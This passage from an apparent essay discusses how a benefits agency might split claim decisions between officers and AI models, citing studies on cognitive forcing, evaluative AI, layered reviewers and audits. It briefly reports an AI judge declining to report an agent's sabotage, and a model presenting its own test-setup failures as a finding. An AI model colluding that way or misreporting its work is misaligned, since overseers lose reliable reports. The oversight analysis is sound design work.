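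A second opinion from the model raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. But the model's opinion was probably less independent than the researchers intended. They had told it to assess each case before considering the doctor's answer, and the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds that a clinician's input can make a model's recommendations better or worse. The agency could avoid this influence by running the model on the file alone and withholding the result until the officer had decided.

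The model can also comment on the officer's reasoning without offering a decision. If the officer wrote that he trusted the agency's doctor because her report was more recent, the model might add that the claimant's own doctor had treated her for years. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, with 21 people choosing investments. In one version, participants wrote down their reasons and a language model added feedback to the text. In the other, it recommended investments directly. Feedback led to slightly better results but took more mental effort, while recommendations gave people more new ideas. Participants' preferences were evenly split between the two.

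The software can also force the officer to think before it shows him a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues called this cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their designs made people give an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Jain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. But people liked the most effective designs least. A hurried officer could also get the advice a second later by typing "refuse" without opening the file.

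In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who decided before receiving the model's opinion were willing to reconsider, even though committing to an answer might make people defend it. Fourteen of these doctors had no further conversation with the model after receiving its opinion, and all 14 still changed something in their answers.

People may even give up their first answers too easily. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people guessed the answer to a question and could then switch to either of two AI answers. Only 7.7% of final answers matched neither. Switching was usually sensible, because people alone got only slightly more than a third of the questions right, while the teams of people and AIs got 81.7%. Picking the best AI for each question would have scored about three quarters. An officer knows his subject much better than these people knew theirs, so he should have less reason to switch.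 If his records show that he always does, claimants gain little from his first answers.

### Giving the officer evidence instead of advice

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with "recommend and defend", where a system gives an answer and then justifies it. In the warehouse worker's case, the model might list her own doctor's letter as evidence for granting the claim and the 40-minute examination as evidence against.

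Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment with 450 people in Germany. Participants looked through posts on a simulated social network, reported illegal ones and chose which legal provision each had broken. Some had no help, some saw one recommended provision with a short justification, and others saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and help containing a planted error on another.

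| | Recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the planted error was a plausible one. The small disadvantage when the AI was right may be due to chance. If it is real, and the AI is wrong with probability $e$, showing arguments produces more right answers only if

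$$0.28\,e > 0.047\,(1-e)$$

which means that $e$ must be above about 14%. By the same figures, people who saw arguments would do better than the AI alone only if it was wrong more than about 20% of the time. These were members of the public applying criminal law, so trained officers might do better. But the calculation suggests that evaluative AI is most useful with a model that is often wrong.

The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. In the version with arguments, the wrong provision had the strongest support, but some of the alternatives had little more than placeholder text. A real model that misinterpreted a claim might write a full and persuasive case for the wrong side.

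Participants who saw the arguments explained their choices in writing no better than those who had no help. This is disappointing for accountability, because an officer must be able to justify even a correct choice to the claimant. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on formal models of argument, which could make them easier to contest. The claimant could then challenge a particular argument, such as the one based on the examination, and see whether the case against her still stood.

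Showing people opposing arguments does not always improve their decisions. When the model was unsure about a sentence, Jain and colleagues showed some of their fact-checkers a complete case for each of two opposite verdicts. These fact-checkers were no more or less accurate than people without help, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

Showing people only the model's search results and quotations worked better. When the model's verdict was right, people who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not make them less accurate. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the verdict was right, but less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. Referring doubtful sentences to people who saw only the evidence raised overall accuracy to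 91.3%.

As the fact-checkers gained experience, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An arrangement that suits newly hired officers could therefore become harmful once they have some practice.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) also found that people could judge an AI's fact-checks well if they could see the evidence, whatever explanation came with it. Participants could open the sources without leaving the page, and they became more critical when a source contradicted the explanation. The benefits agency could do the same by linking to both medical reports beside anything the model writes about them.

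Finding the right evidence is harder in a long case file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a study with a Canadian child welfare agency in which language models could trace themes through case notes but could not correctly identify which notes contained information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases. If a model missed the letter from the claimant's doctor, the officer would still make the decision himself, but from incomplete facts. Listing every document in the file, including those the model did not use, would at least show him what else there was to read.

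Having a model gather facts may also save less time than expected. In a randomised trial with real past cases, examiners rated an AI fact-finding system highly, but it did not improve the quality or efficiency of their work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot that helped caseworkers in Los Angeles with benefit rules. The caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

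Agencies are still interested in this arrangement. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reports on a project to help food stamp staff interpret complex federal rules. The officer still makes the decision when a model helps in this way, or when it drafts a letter after he has decided.

### Separating proposal, approval and audit

DeBardeleben argues that, whichever arrangement the agency chooses, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Because no sanction can deter the model, he wants to build some of the discipline that sanctions would provide into the system around it, an approach he calls engineered heterogeneity. It resembles the accounting practice of not letting the person who writes the cheques also approve them and check the books.

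In his example, one agent drafts a change to a scientific simulation, and a critic examines the change and the evidence for it. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval, and the software that carries out changes can work only in a restricted area. Later, an auditor reviews many decisions together for signs that checks have weakened or that the agent has gained authority.

At the benefits agency, one model could propose a refusal and another could search the full file for evidence against it. If the agency's doctor and the claimant's doctor disagreed, the software could hold the refusal until an officer had made his own decision. An auditor who did not report to the claims manager would look for trends over several months. If the share of these cases in which the agency followed its own doctor and refused the claim rose from 60% to 85%, the trend would need an explanation, even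 though each refusal might look reasonable.

The checks are useful only if they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose the first model makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims. A critic that catches 80% of them leaves 10. If the critic can't detect 30 of those errors because it shares the first model's weaknesses, and catches 80% of the other 20, it leaves 34. DeBardeleben therefore wants reviewers to have a different task or independent information, and sometimes a separately built system. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses, because their developers train them on similar text with similar methods. In one Anthropic simulation he cites, an AI judge declined to report an agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work.

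Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. If the officer knows a critic has already examined the claim, he may assume it found any missing evidence. One named person should therefore remain accountable for the result, no matter how many checks come before it.

DeBardeleben would match the controls to how much a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. Tomašev and colleagues likewise call for stricter limits on irreversible tasks. They add that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. At the benefits agency, the controls might look like this:

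| What the model can do | How easily the agency can undo it | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a file | Easily, if nobody has relied on it | Links to the documents and occasional checks |
| Ask a doctor for another report | Fairly easily, though it causes delay | Limits on what it can request, and a complete log |
| Grant a claim | It can stop future payments, but recovering past ones is harder | A spending limit and random audits |
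| Refuse a claim | It can pay arrears, but can't undo an eviction | A decision by an officer if the evidence conflicts |
| Stop an existing pension | Much the same, and the claimant may depend on it immediately | Advance notice, independent approval and a delay before it takes effect |

He also recommends giving a model only the permissions it needs, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and blocking actions when the model's authority is unclear. The agency should be able to stop the model from outside the system. A less capable model that can only queue proposals may be safer than a more capable one with direct access and poor records.

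### How better models change the choice

A benefits agency that decided a year ago how to divide decisions between its staff and a model may need a different division now. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether language models could rank homeless households by how urgently they needed help. The rankings barely correlated with established scoring systems and predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those systems did. But the caseworkers' decisions may not have been right, and the models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

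More recent tests show that even the strongest models still fall short at professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that people do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because someone would have to correct or reject the work.

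The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. A benefits agency could run into a similar problem if software cut off the end of a file and the model refused the claim because evidence was missing.

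Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high general ranking does not show that a model is ready for a particular job.

Results are similar on a test closer to benefit claims. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* measures how well models help people navigate the food stamp system. On 12 October 2026, the best score was 76.93%, by Claude Opus 5, which took about half an hour and cost $3.95 per test. Advising applicants is different from deciding disability claims, so the agency can't use this score to estimate $e_m$. But the result gives little support for letting a model handle every kind of benefits work alone.

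A model can also answer a question correctly but miss something the person needed to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by a company that sells AI training data, describes a woman who asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break, but did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027 if the sale was delayed. Similarly, a model could correctly refuse a claimant one benefit without noticing that she qualified for another.

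Models are likely to reach an acceptable standard on some tasks well before others. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The next table shows how the same thing might happen at the benefits agency, using invented error rates and the referral rule with $H$ = 5,000, $r$ = 60 and $A$ = 0.

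| Kind of claim | Officer's error rate | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate | Who should decide with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple check of dates and documents | 2% | 4% | 0.5% | The model, instead of the officer |
| Medical reports that agree | 3% | 5% | 2% | The model, instead of the officer |
| Medical reports that conflict | 10% | 18% | 13% | Still the officer |

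If a later model got only 11% of the conflicting cases wrong, the agency would give those to the model too under the rule, unless having an officer answer for them was worth more than 10. To apply the rule, the agency would need good estimates of both error rates for each kind of claim, and these are hardest to get where careful experts disagree.

Officers' error rate may also rise, since they lose practice once the model takes over the easy claims. The agency could send officers a random sample of easy claims and have them decide without seeing the model's answer. At an agency with 50,000 claims a year, a 1% sample would mean 500 reviews and cost 30,000. It would give officers some practice and help show whether a new version of the model had become much worse at claims that no officer would otherwise read.
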